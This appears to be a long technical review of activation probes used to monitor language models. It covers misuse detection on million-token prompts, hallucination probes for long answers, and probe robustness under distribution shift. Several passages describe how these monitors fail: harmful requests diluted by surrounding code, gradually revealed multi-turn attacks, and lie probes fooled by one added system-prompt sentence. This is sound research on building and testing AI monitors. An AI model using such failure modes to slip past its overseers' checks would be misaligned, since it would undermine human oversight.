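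Cunningham and colleagues limit the problem by passing each token's score through the sigmoid function σ before averaging, which caps each score at 1. In the example, the stray token would then bring the average to 0.63 and the request would bring it to 0.95, so the request ranks higher. The formula in Kramár and colleagues' paper averages the raw scores. If their code does the same, some of the 13.55% false positive rate may come from the missing sigmoid rather than from exponential averaging itself.

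Besides long text, harmless multi-turn conversations about security can set off this probe. It flagged 75.41% of them, compared with 8.20% for the mean-pooled probe. One suspicious phrase can be enough to trigger a flag, even when the rest of the conversation makes clear that nothing is wrong.

The false positive rate rose less with length than it would if each token had an independent chance of triggering a false alarm. Even if the short harmless prompts had 10,000 tokens each, the long ones would be about 90 times as long, and independence would raise a false positive rate of 1.01% to 60%. The actual rate was less than a quarter of that, which suggests that false alarms cluster in certain prompts.

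### MultiMax

MultiMax adds up each head's highest token score, which gives the text a score of

Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j),

where v_h is the weight vector of head h and y_j is token j's activation after the small network. The 10-head version missed one long attack and the 20-head version missed none. But harmless prompts also score higher as they get longer, while the threshold stays where the short prompts put it.

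Going from 10 heads to 20 doubles the number of maxima that contribute to the total, and it raised the share of harmless long prompts that the probe flagged from 7.76% to 82.14%. The increase was much smaller, from 1.85% to 6.53%, when Kramár and colleagues trained with rolling windows but took plain maxima at test time. When they used rolling windows at test time as well, the rate was almost the same with 10 heads (1.23%) as with 20 (1.0%).

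The 82.14% figure comes from one trained copy of the MultiMax probe. Another copy might do far better or worse, because MultiMax probes varied a great deal with their starting weights. There was no sign of trouble in the short validation data, and on short harmless prompts in the test set, this copy's false positive rate was 1.12%, almost the same as the mean-pooled linear probe's.

It also helps to train the probe with the same rule it will use at test time. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe in the ordinary way and switched it to maxima at test time, it flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. The 10-head probe trained with maxima flagged 7.76%. In training with attention weights, a high score on an irrelevant token does little harm as long as the token's weight is low. Taking the maximum discards those weights, so any high score that training left uncorrected can trigger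 a flag.

### The rolling-window attention probe

McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention. For the ten tokens ending at position t, each head computes

v̄_t = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j,

where v_j is the token's score, a_j is its attention weight, and both sums run over those ten tokens. The final step is a maximum over t.

A request surrounded by code still fills its own windows, so the probe missed only 3.03% of long attacks. A stray token shares its window with nine neighbours. With equal weights, the token scoring 12 in the example above gives a window average of 0.3, well below the request's 3. Attention can raise that average by putting most of the weight on the stray token, but this was probably rare, because false alarms rose only from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones.

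Out of 10,000 harmless long prompts, the rolling-window probe would flag about 120, the exponential average about 1,360 and the 20-head MultiMax probe about 8,200. Kramár and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a language model for a second check. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the overall error. For long prompts, each unnecessary check means reading another 900,000 tokens.

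### What a stricter threshold changes

Some of these error rates reflect the choice of threshold more than the quality of the probe. Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, which raises the thresholds. The change may also have affected which of the 100 copies they selected.

The 20-head MultiMax probe's false positive rate on long prompts then fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while it still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. Most long attacks must therefore have already scored higher than most harmless long prompts, with most of both groups above the old threshold. However, the share of short attacks missed rose from 9.51% to 18.33%, since no single threshold suits both lengths when scores rise with length.

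The rolling-window probe at the original setting missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Both rates were lower than those of the other probes at the stricter setting, where the exponential average had 4.76% and 4.19% and the 10-head MultiMax probe had 3.90% and 3.33%. A higher threshold therefore does not explain the rolling-window probe's advantage. At the stricter setting, its miss rate rose to 9.96%, so a badly chosen threshold can hurt it too.

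For the mean and attention probes, the stricter setting made the existing problem worse: they missed 100% and 92.21% of long attacks.

### Better architecture or longer training data?

The attention probe improved without a new design once it was trained on long prompts as well as short ones (last row of the table). It missed 1.34% of long attacks, down from 87.88%, and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. Its weighted test error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the rolling-window probe's 2.64%. The comparison isn't exact, since neither of the attention probe's long-prompt error rates fits the sample sizes behind the other rows. Kramár and colleagues probably tested it on a somewhat different set.

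The drawback was the 22-fold rise in training cost. To handle the long activations, Kramár and colleagues had to write their own data-loading pipeline, use smaller batches, and interleave the datasets to keep the mix steady within each pass. The pipeline made the accelerators about five times more productive, so a developer without it might pay much more.

How much the extra resources matter depends on how many probes a developer trains. Kramár and colleagues were searching through designs. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Needing 22 times the resources for every trial would be a serious obstacle to such a search. A developer who trains one probe on a few thousand prompts and then runs it on all traffic may well find the extra resources worthwhile.

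Kramár and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve's best design as further evidence that architecture can replace long training data. Trained only on short text, it missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. But the search scored designs partly on their missed attacks and false alarms on long prompts, so long text influenced the design even though it wasn't used to train the weights. This makes the result weaker evidence than those for the probes that people designed. A milder version of this concern applies to the rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues singled out after seeing the test results of all the candidates.

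A probe design that copes with length may not cope with other changes. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually, compared with 8.58% of short attacks. Its window of ten neighbouring tokens may contain nothing incriminating when the evidence is spread over a conversation. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks. The exponential average missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the obvious remedy is to collect more.

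When training and test data match, there may be no reason to replace plain attention probes. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using public classification datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, on topics including ethics, truthfulness and news categories. The attention probe and AlphaEvolve's design tied for the highest median AUROC, 0.983. The rolling-window and MultiMax probes, whose pooling rules were made for very long prompts, did slightly worse, at about 0.979.

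In the same experiment, on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If those settings also hurt the linear probes in the cyberattack experiment, better training would lower those probes' error rates on short prompts and perhaps reduce the exponential average's false alarms. It would not fix the mean's failure on long prompts, because the request is such a small share of the text. The attention probe failed in the same way even though the settings suited it.

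### How far the results apply

The long prompts are artificial in a way that favours local pooling, because each contains a complete harmful request in one place, surrounded by unrelated code. A real user might upload a large project and ask for a change whose purpose is clear only from several files, and a ten-token window could miss that purpose. Kramár and colleagues also tested only one main domain, and nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment because the prompts and the model are private.

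The error bars are also wide. With 231 attacks, a miss rate of 3.03% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 6.1%, and a miss rate of 1.73% has an interval of 0.7% to 4.4%. So the long attacks alone don't show that the exponential average catches more than the rolling window. Kramár and colleagues estimated how much the results would vary with new sets of 100 copies. The rolling-window probe had a lower weighted error than the ordinary attention probe in over 99.6% of their simulations, but beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51%. The large differences in the table are reliable, but the table doesn't establish the order of the best few probes.

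A small public experiment supports the point about dilution. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) built their own MultiMax probe for the open model Qwen3.5-9B and trained it to find personal data inserted into documents of up to 2,048 tokens. It classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a small neural network reading the mean activation classified 72% correctly. Training and test documents were equally long, so averaging can hide a short passage even without a length shift. The two probes also read different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Because the inserted text came from a different dataset than the documents around it, MultiMax may have detected the change in source rather than the personal data. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether MultiMax's false alarms increase in longer documents.

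Kramár and colleagues measured only two ranges of length, with nothing between short prompts and nearly a million tokens. In their long attacks, the request also makes up a smaller share of the text as the total length grows. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of length from this dilution, although it tests guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and not probes. When harmless text filled the extra space, the share of unsafe samples detected fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When repeated unsafe text filled it, the share fell less, from about 85% to 67%, which suggests that dilution caused most of the first drop and length caused the rest.

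Prompt length also appears to hurt a detector that reads activations when there is little harmless text to dilute the harmful content. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a method that compares a prompt's last-token activations with those of 100 stored examples and classifies the prompt by a vote among the nearest. With stored examples of at most 256 tokens, its AUROC for harmful content averaged 0.74 on prompts of that length and 0.55 on prompts of over 1,000 tokens. The harmful topic ran through most of the long prompts, so harmless text is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Replacing the stored examples with longer ones raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.72.

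Ronchetti tested a nearest-neighbour vote, which may be more sensitive than a linear probe to a general drift in the activations. But AUROC fell at lengths of a few thousand tokens, which many ordinary documents reach, and resetting the threshold could not repair the drop because AUROC measures ranking.

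## Do probes trained on short answers work on long ones?

Probes trained on short answers are less accurate on long ones, even at lengths far below the million tokens at which mean pooling fails. Linear probes trained on trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on multi-paragraph answers than probes trained on multi-paragraph answers. In a larger comparison, probes did little better than chance on datasets they weren't trained on, where answers averaged 37 words. Labels are part of the problem. A single true-or-false label works for a short answer, which usually makes one claim, but it can't describe a long answer that makes many claims, often some true and some false.

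### One label for many claims

Much of the early work on detecting false answers used questions with one brief answer. Such an answer, like the name of a novel's author, is either right or wrong, so one label is enough. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, for example, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. That variation is a sign of uncertainty, and measuring it directly requires sampling several answers.

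If each claim in a model-written biography has an independent 5% chance of being false, a biography with one claim has a 5% chance of containing an error, one with 20 claims has a 64% chance, and one with 50 claims has a 92% chance. If the label is "contains an error", nearly all long answers are positive, and the label depends more on the answer's length than on the model's reliability.

This makes the confound with length worse. For a mean-pooled probe that uses the difference of class means, the weight vector is now roughly

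w = f·u + (z̄⁺ − z̄⁻)·v,

where the second term is the same length term as before, u is now the direction for falsehood, and f is the share of an erroneous answer's tokens that belong to false claims. With one false claim in twenty, f is about 0.05. The useful part of w shrinks twentyfold and the length part does not.

How well length predicts the label depends on the task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. For question answering, ranking the answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.71, and linear probes gave 0.86 to 0.87. For summaries and descriptions of structured data, length was close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.48, while the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.88. The probes on those two tasks must have used something besides length, but a question-answering result would be hard to interpret without a length-only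 baseline.

A developer can keep one label per answer and change how token activations are pooled. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) treats an answer as a bag of tokens, of which only a few may carry evidence of the error. Fujikawa and Sato pass each token's activation through a small network and take the largest value of each output feature across the tokens. Averaging would dilute the evidence in both training and use. In their analysis, if s of an answer's T tokens are informative, the squared gradient, which governs how much the answer corrects the detector, is larger for the maximum than for the mean by a factor that grows like (T/s)². With 5 informative tokens out of 500, the factor is 10,000, up to a constant. This result assumes that the other tokens contribute nothing, and they do not claim that max-pooling makes the whole detector train faster. Better pooling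 also can't fix a dataset in which almost every long answer has the same label.

The alternative is to label smaller pieces of text. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) labels each step of a model's written reasoning. On three models, building the probe's input from steps instead of one average over everything raised its AUROC by about 3% to 6%, with the labels unchanged. Researchers can also label individual names or dates.

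### Labelling names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025) trained probes to find hallucinated entities, which are names, dates, citations and similar details that a model has made up or got wrong. An entity has a clear first and last token, so every token in the answer can have its own label. Claims are harder to label this way because they may be spread over a sentence, and methods for checking them usually have to rewrite them first.

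To get long answers, Obeso and colleagues took the 2,280 fact-seeking prompts in LongFact and wrote about ten times as many new ones, covering specialised topics, biographies, court cases and requests for references. They asked for as many specific details as possible and allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. Claude's annotations occasionally referred to text that wasn't in the answer, so the researchers discarded any entity that did not match the original wording.

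These labels are usable but noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The annotator caught 729 (81%) of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, and the 175 it missed were never picked out for labelling. In training data, the tokens in a missed error would count as ordinary text, so the probe would learn to treat them as correct. To reduce this effect, the training loss weights tokens inside labelled entities ten times as heavily as other tokens.

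The probe itself is a plain linear one that gives token i a probability p_i of belonging to a hallucinated entity. Labelling all of an entity's tokens as false is too crude, though, since in "born in 2002" the mistake may sit only in the last two digits. The loss therefore combines two terms:

(1 − ω) · (weighted cross-entropy over all tokens) + ω · (cross-entropy over entities, using each entity's highest p_i).

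ω goes from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. One high-scoring token in a false entity is enough to satisfy the second term, but every token in a true entity must score low. At test time, an entity's score is again its highest token score.

This removes most of the pooling problem. In the long answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller Meta model, the median entity has 5 tokens and 90% have at most 13. The maximum is therefore taken over only a few tokens, regardless of answer length. Any remaining drop in performance on long answers has to come from the activations, the kind of content or the labels.

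For that model, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of long answers and answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC for individual entities and includes three measures of uncertainty that need no training: how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens (perplexity), how spread out its next-token predictions were (entropy), and how much sampled continuations varied in meaning (semantic entropy).

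| Method | Short answers (TriviaQA) | Long answers (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Long answers are a harder test, since every method does worse on them, including methods that need no training and so can't be hurt by a mismatch between training and test data. The short test is also artificially clean because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The linear probe's score drops the least between short and long answers, but entropy scores slightly higher on trivia. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the linear probe finds only 59% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers at a 10% false positive rate.

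Among long answers, changing the source did not lower the probe's score. It scored 0.86 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that Obeso and colleagues kept out of training. This shift was fairly mild, because the new prompts in the training set included medical topics and the same annotator labelled both sets.

### Transfer in both directions

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, because trivia questions come with reference answers and need no web search. Obeso and colleagues therefore tested whether probes trained only on short answers work on long ones. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with either short or long answers alone, varied the number of examples, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

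On long answers, probes trained on short answers improved with more training data, but at every training-set size they scored about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long answers (slightly less than 0.10, according to the plot's caption). If the long-trained probes scored about 0.85, as the probe in the table did, the short-trained ones would have scored around 0.75, which is no better than perplexity, a method that requires no labels.

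Probes trained only on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, with an AUROC within 0.05. Training on a mix of both gave the best results overall.

The asymmetry makes sense if long answers contain most of what short ones do, and more. A long answer includes dates, quantities, references and places, at many positions and after many contexts, while each trivia example supplies one labelled entity that answers the question. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because a thousand long answers contain many times more labelled entities than a thousand short ones. The probe trained on long answers therefore has more data at the same point on the plot.

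The short and long answers were also labeled differently. For trivia, a language model compared the answer with a reference. For long answers, an entity was labeled as hallucinated whenever the annotator couldn't find enough evidence for it, which will include some obscure but true details. Training on trivia doesn't teach a probe to flag those details, and missing them lowers its AUROC. The experiment therefore shows that short data are a poor substitute for long data, but not that the number of tokens is the reason.

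Entity labels also leave out some errors. If an answer names a real senator and a real treaty but invents the senator's opposition to it, no single entity is false. The annotator sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but not systematically.

### Five degrees of shift

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports more discouraging results from a much broader experiment, with over 2,000 probes trained to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Its evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test set and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed while making the training data progressively less like the test set. Each answer gets one label and one score.

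Three of the test sets have short answers, averaging 2.1 words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (questions in a conversation). The other three have longer answers, averaging 37.5 words: PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Even these longer answers would count as short in most other work, including Obeso and colleagues'.

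Stacey and colleagues measure success with the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe is least sure of, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe discards wrong answers first, so the average rises. The ratio compares the area A under this curve with the areas for a random order and for a perfect one:

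(A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

The ratio is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random order, and negative when the probe does worse than chance. For example, suppose a probe discards two wrong and two right answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The average correctness of the remaining answers starts at 1/2, then becomes 2/3, 1/2 and 1 as answers are discarded. With the perfect order it is 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, and with a random order it stays at 1/2 on average. In total, the probe's values exceed the random ones by 2/3, and the perfect order's values exceed them by 7/6, so the ratio is 0.57. The AUROC for the probe's order is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, the ratio can also be used when correctness is a matter of degree.

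The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Its input is the middle layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The second column lists the training data used when the test set was TriviaQA.

| Training data | When testing on TriviaQA | Short answers | Long answers | Long answers, scored by GPT-5 |
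|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, same task | MedQuAD (medical questions) | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | three summary datasets | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

On short answers, the ratio falls from 0.63 to 0.46 when the test dataset is left out of an otherwise varied training mix, and to 0.32 in the setting intended as the largest shift. On long answers, the ratio starts about half as high and falls to nearly zero once the test dataset is left out. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar, with a ratio on long answers of 0.32 when the probe was trained on the same dataset and 0.01 when that dataset was left out. None of the eleven trained methods that Stacey and colleagues compared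 scored above 0.12 on Llama's long answers in any shifted setting.

For short answers, training on one dataset from the same task did worse than training on several from a different task. The rows are therefore not really in order of difficulty, and variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the task. The main results come from a single random seed. Over five seeds, the ratio on SciQ alone had a standard deviation of 0.07 for leave-one-out and 0.10 for several datasets from a different task, although averaging over three test sets roughly halved these deviations. The differences among the shifted results for long answers are too small to interpret.

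The table also does not measure transfer from short answers to long ones. When PubMedQA is the test set, the leave-one-out training mix includes both sets of news summaries, so the probe was trained on answers of similar length and still fails. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that length, task, subject and difficulty all change together in their design. They find that probes for longer answers transfer worse between datasets, which could happen even if length itself did not hurt transfer.

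### Linear probes

Stacey and colleagues compared linear probes with the small network on a smaller version of the evaluation, which used SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA and averaged results over Llama and Gemma. The outcome depended on how they fitted the weights.

| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
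| Linear, exact solution on reduced activations | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Linear, exact solution with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A linear probe fitted by gradient descent did about as well as the network. The exact least-squares solution did far worse, probably because, with several thousand weights and only 1,800 training examples, it fitted the noise in the labels. Compressing the activations first or penalising large weights recovered some of the lost performance.

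These averages mix two short datasets with one long one, but a second linear analysis reports them separately. For Llama, Stacey and colleagues compressed the middle-layer activations to two directions chosen to predict correctness, in effect a heavily constrained linear probe. They then measured the rank correlation between its predictions and actual correctness. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.54 when the training data came from the same dataset and 0.26 with leave-one-out training. On PubMedQA, the same change lowered it from 0.35 to −0.07.

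The leave-one-out probe for PubMedQA fitted its own training mix better than the matched probe fitted PubMedQA, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.38 on the training data. A good fit in training therefore did not predict good transfer to PubMedQA. Because the matched probe still detected a signal on held-out PubMedQA answers, the activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed, which is called concept shift.

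### Choices that only matter after a shift

Several design choices hardly affected results on familiar data but mattered a good deal on other data. Stacey and colleagues tested the small network on six models. When it was trained and tested on the same dataset, it scored 0.59 using the middle layer and 0.55 using the last layer. When it was trained on a different task, those scores fell to 0.20 and 0.05. A developer who chose a layer by validating on the training distribution would have little reason to avoid the last one.

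The choice of tokens followed the same pattern. Averaging over the answer's tokens gave 0.59 on the same dataset and reading the last token gave 0.57, and both gave 0.27 with leave-one-out. After training on a different task, averaging gave 0.20 and the last token 0.08. Averaging was therefore the best rule here, although it was the worst for a short attack in a million tokens of code. The answers are brief and the label describes the whole answer, so there is little irrelevant text to dilute the signal. When Stacey and colleagues also averaged over the prompt's tokens, the ratio for Llama and Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.33 even without a shift.

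Training on four times as many examples of the same kind helped only slightly. Llama's leave-one-out result on the reduced evaluation rose from 0.36 to 0.40, and the result for a different task rose from 0.30 to 0.32.

A developer may not need a probe for short answers. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, gave a ratio of 0.57 on Llama. This measure isn't trained, so it has no training distribution to shift away from. Only one of the eleven existing methods in the comparison beat it in any shifted setting, with 0.59 for leave-one-out. A new method from Stacey and colleagues reached 0.61 in the same setting. Both methods combine a trained probe with the answer's probability, so neither shows that a probe alone does better. For long answers, the answer's probability was useless, with a ratio of −0.01. The product shrinks as more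 tokens are added, so it partly reflects length, but perplexity, which corrects for length, reached only 0.03. The best of nine untrained measures reached 0.10 on long answers.

### How much of the failure comes from the label?

Training and testing a probe requires labeling answers as correct or incorrect, and the usual measures of correctness disagree on long answers. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a small language model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference text. They also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge.

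Rescoring the same probes with GPT-5 raised the leave-one-out result for long answers from 0.03 to 0.14 (last column of the ProbeDrift table) and barely changed the same-dataset result. The drop between the two shrank from 0.29 to 0.19, so about a third of the apparent failure depends on the measure of correctness. The change varied widely across datasets. PubMedQA rose from 0.04 to 0.32 and XSum from 0.07 to 0.16, while CNN/DailyMail fell from −0.03 to −0.07.

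In PubMedQA, labels can depend on answer length. Some of the model's answers are just "yes" or "no", while others add an explanation. The bare answers get low AlignScores, even though they can be correct. A probe trained on these labels can therefore do better by detecting whether an answer includes an explanation, but this won't help on datasets where every answer has a similar form. Stacey and colleagues found that separating bare answers from explained ones was not enough for good performance, however.

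Changing the training labels as well made a larger difference. A probe trained on GPT-5's labels for PubMedQA scored 0.69 on the same dataset and 0.31 with leave-one-out when GPT-5 also did the scoring. With AlignScore, the same probe scored −0.08 and −0.11. Both scoring methods are meant to measure correctness, yet switching between them changed the probe's results from positive to negative, even without a shift in the text.

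There is some weak reason to prefer GPT-5 to AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues measured how well each automatic score agreed with one author's preferences between 50 pairs of XSum summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.52 and AlignScore 0.32, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. On TriviaQA, where correctness is easy to judge, they reached 0.94 and 0.84. A probe both trained and graded on GPT-5's scores may also do well by learning patterns specific to GPT-5's judgments.

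### Entity probes on whole answers

Stacey and colleagues also ran the probes that Obeso and colleagues had published for Llama-3.1-8B, treating each answer as a single entity. The average ratio was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. Entity labels, 10,000 training examples, and small trained changes to the language model itself did not help these probes on the long answers, although the model changes had made them more accurate than linear probes in the original experiments.

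The retest doesn't show that entity labels don't work. Even on TriviaQA, which was part of the probes' training data, the ratio was only 0.37, whereas Obeso and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.97 for this type of probe, so the retest must differ from the original in more than answer length. It includes the ambiguous trivia questions that the original test left out, and it uses AlignScore as the label. Two of the three long datasets are summaries, where the typical error is a statement that contradicts the source article, and Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not target such errors. Most importantly, the retest gives an entire answer one score and one label, which the entity probes were built to avoid.

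## What happens when the text comes from another source or is written in another style?

A probe trained on machine-written text can work fairly well on text from other sources. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained to detect high-stakes situations had an AUROC above 0.99 on new text from the same generator and averaged about 0.92 on six other datasets. Some probes for lies did far worse after a much smaller change. A new sentence in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, reduced them to chance or made them rank lies above true answers. The amount of change in the text is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe's performance will drop. It seems to matter more whether the change breaks a correlation that the probe relied on in training.

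### One synthetic training set, six other sources

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice can. They had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. One pair has a teacher who discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea and a teacher whose pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible apart from the stakes.

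The messages varied in tone (casual, overly polite, angry or vulnerable), language (English, French, German or Hindi), format, and length (about 20 to 200 words). GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7. They also removed messages with the most telltale words, such as "minor". The finished dataset had about 8,000 messages.

They tested on six existing datasets. They class five as natural and one, ToolACE, as synthetic, although the HH-RLHF dialogues also include replies from a language model. The table compares these datasets with synthetic messages held out of training.

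| Dataset | Content | Mean tokens | Vocabulary divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test set | GPT-4o's messages | 98.7 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 22.8 | 0.82 | 14.98 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 169.7 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Dialogues with a chatbot | 275.7 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 327.9 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
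| MT Samples | Medical reports | 784.5 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| ToolACE | Dialogues with tool calls | 804.1 | 2.11 | 7.05 |

Vocabulary divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a dataset's token frequencies and those of the training messages, and it is 0 when the frequencies are identical. A lower perplexity means Llama-3.3-70B predicts the text more accurately. Four of the sources have lower perplexity than GPT-4o's messages, and two have higher perplexity.

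GPT-4o labelled the test datasets with the same instructions it had used for the training messages, so a change in the labelling method can't explain the loss, unlike in some of the experiments on long answers. The researchers again left out ambiguous cases, which real traffic would include, so the AUROC in deployment would probably be lower than 0.92.

On the datasets that produced the drop from 0.99 to 0.92, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate was low on every dataset except MT Samples. The probes also tended to underestimate the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. A developer who kept a threshold chosen on synthetic messages would probably miss more high-stakes texts than expected.

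### Which change caused the loss?

Length, topic, format and author all changed together, so the average loss alone doesn't show the effect of source or style. But McKenzie and colleagues also varied some properties separately within the synthetic data. They trained an attention probe on messages of one length, tone, language or format, tested it on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

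These results make it less likely that tone or language alone caused the loss. They are weaker evidence about length, because the longest synthetic messages had about 200 words, while the ToolACE dialogues average 800 tokens. The angry messages GPT-4o wrote may also be easier for probes to handle than those from real users.

The losses don't simply follow the distances in the table either. The AUROC was 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, whose vocabulary is closest to that of the training messages, but 0.95 on HH-RLHF, which has more than twice the divergence and much longer texts. Less reliable labels for Aya may explain part of the difference. When the researchers checked about 20 texts per dataset by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 89% of ratings for HH-RLHF but only 75% for Aya, where many prompts require knowledge of a particular culture.

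Poor labels are less likely to explain the results on Mental Health, where the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. The probes did worse there than almost all the language models in the comparison, including small ones that McKenzie and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages, so the training text was evidently good enough for other classifiers to do better. The probes raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on some longer posts about depression. The researchers say they don't know why the probes underperformed.

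On ToolACE, the probes instead missed many high-stakes texts because the stakes depended on where the system was used. A request for a stock price is routine in most settings but can be high-stakes when an agent supplies real-time trading information for a financial company. This dependence on setting is closer to concept shift than to a change of style.

Single words can also mislead the probe. In a set of about 100 hand-written prompts, the probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts. A classifier that used only word counts was 88.9% accurate on the training set, so vocabulary was a strong cue there. But the attention probe did far better than a word-frequency classifier on the six other datasets, so it must have learned more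 than a list of alarming words.

### A few examples from the new source

McKenzie and colleagues also tested how much a probe improves with some labelled text from the source it will monitor. They took a probe trained on the synthetic messages and continued training it on texts from the new source, half of them high-stakes. They did this for HH-RLHF, ToolACE, MT Samples and MTS Dialog, the four datasets that had texts set aside for development.

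Training on just 32 new examples raised the probes' average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model in the comparison, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. That model had not been trained on the new examples, so the comparison shows how much they help a probe, but it is only weak evidence on whether probes are better than language models when both can use them.

When new examples were scarce, probes trained only on them did much worse than probes trained on the synthetic messages first. The synthetic data still helped with 256 new examples, but less. Training on synthetic text first and new text second worked best, slightly better than mixing them from the start.

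The improvement shows that the original probe had missed a usable signal, but not which property of the new text it had to learn, because these examples also changed every property at once. The experiment left out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, which had no development texts. It is therefore unknown whether 32 examples would have helped on Mental Health, where the probes did worst relative to other methods.

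### Translations and cartoon characters

Kantamneni and colleagues made more controlled changes to eight datasets for Gemma-2-9B. They changed the language of three of them. In three others, which contained questions about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. They replaced the last two, a grammar task and a logical inference task, with harder public versions.

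They trained two kinds of probe on the original prompts and tested them on 300 altered ones. One was ordinary logistic regression on the raw activation. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation using a few features from a large set, in this case about 114 of about 131,000. Since each feature is supposed to represent one recognisable concept, a probe built from a few of them might ignore superficial changes.

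Logistic regression on the raw activations usually did better on the altered prompts. In one task, for example, the other approach used a single feature to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The feature's AUROC was 0.99 in English but fell to 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

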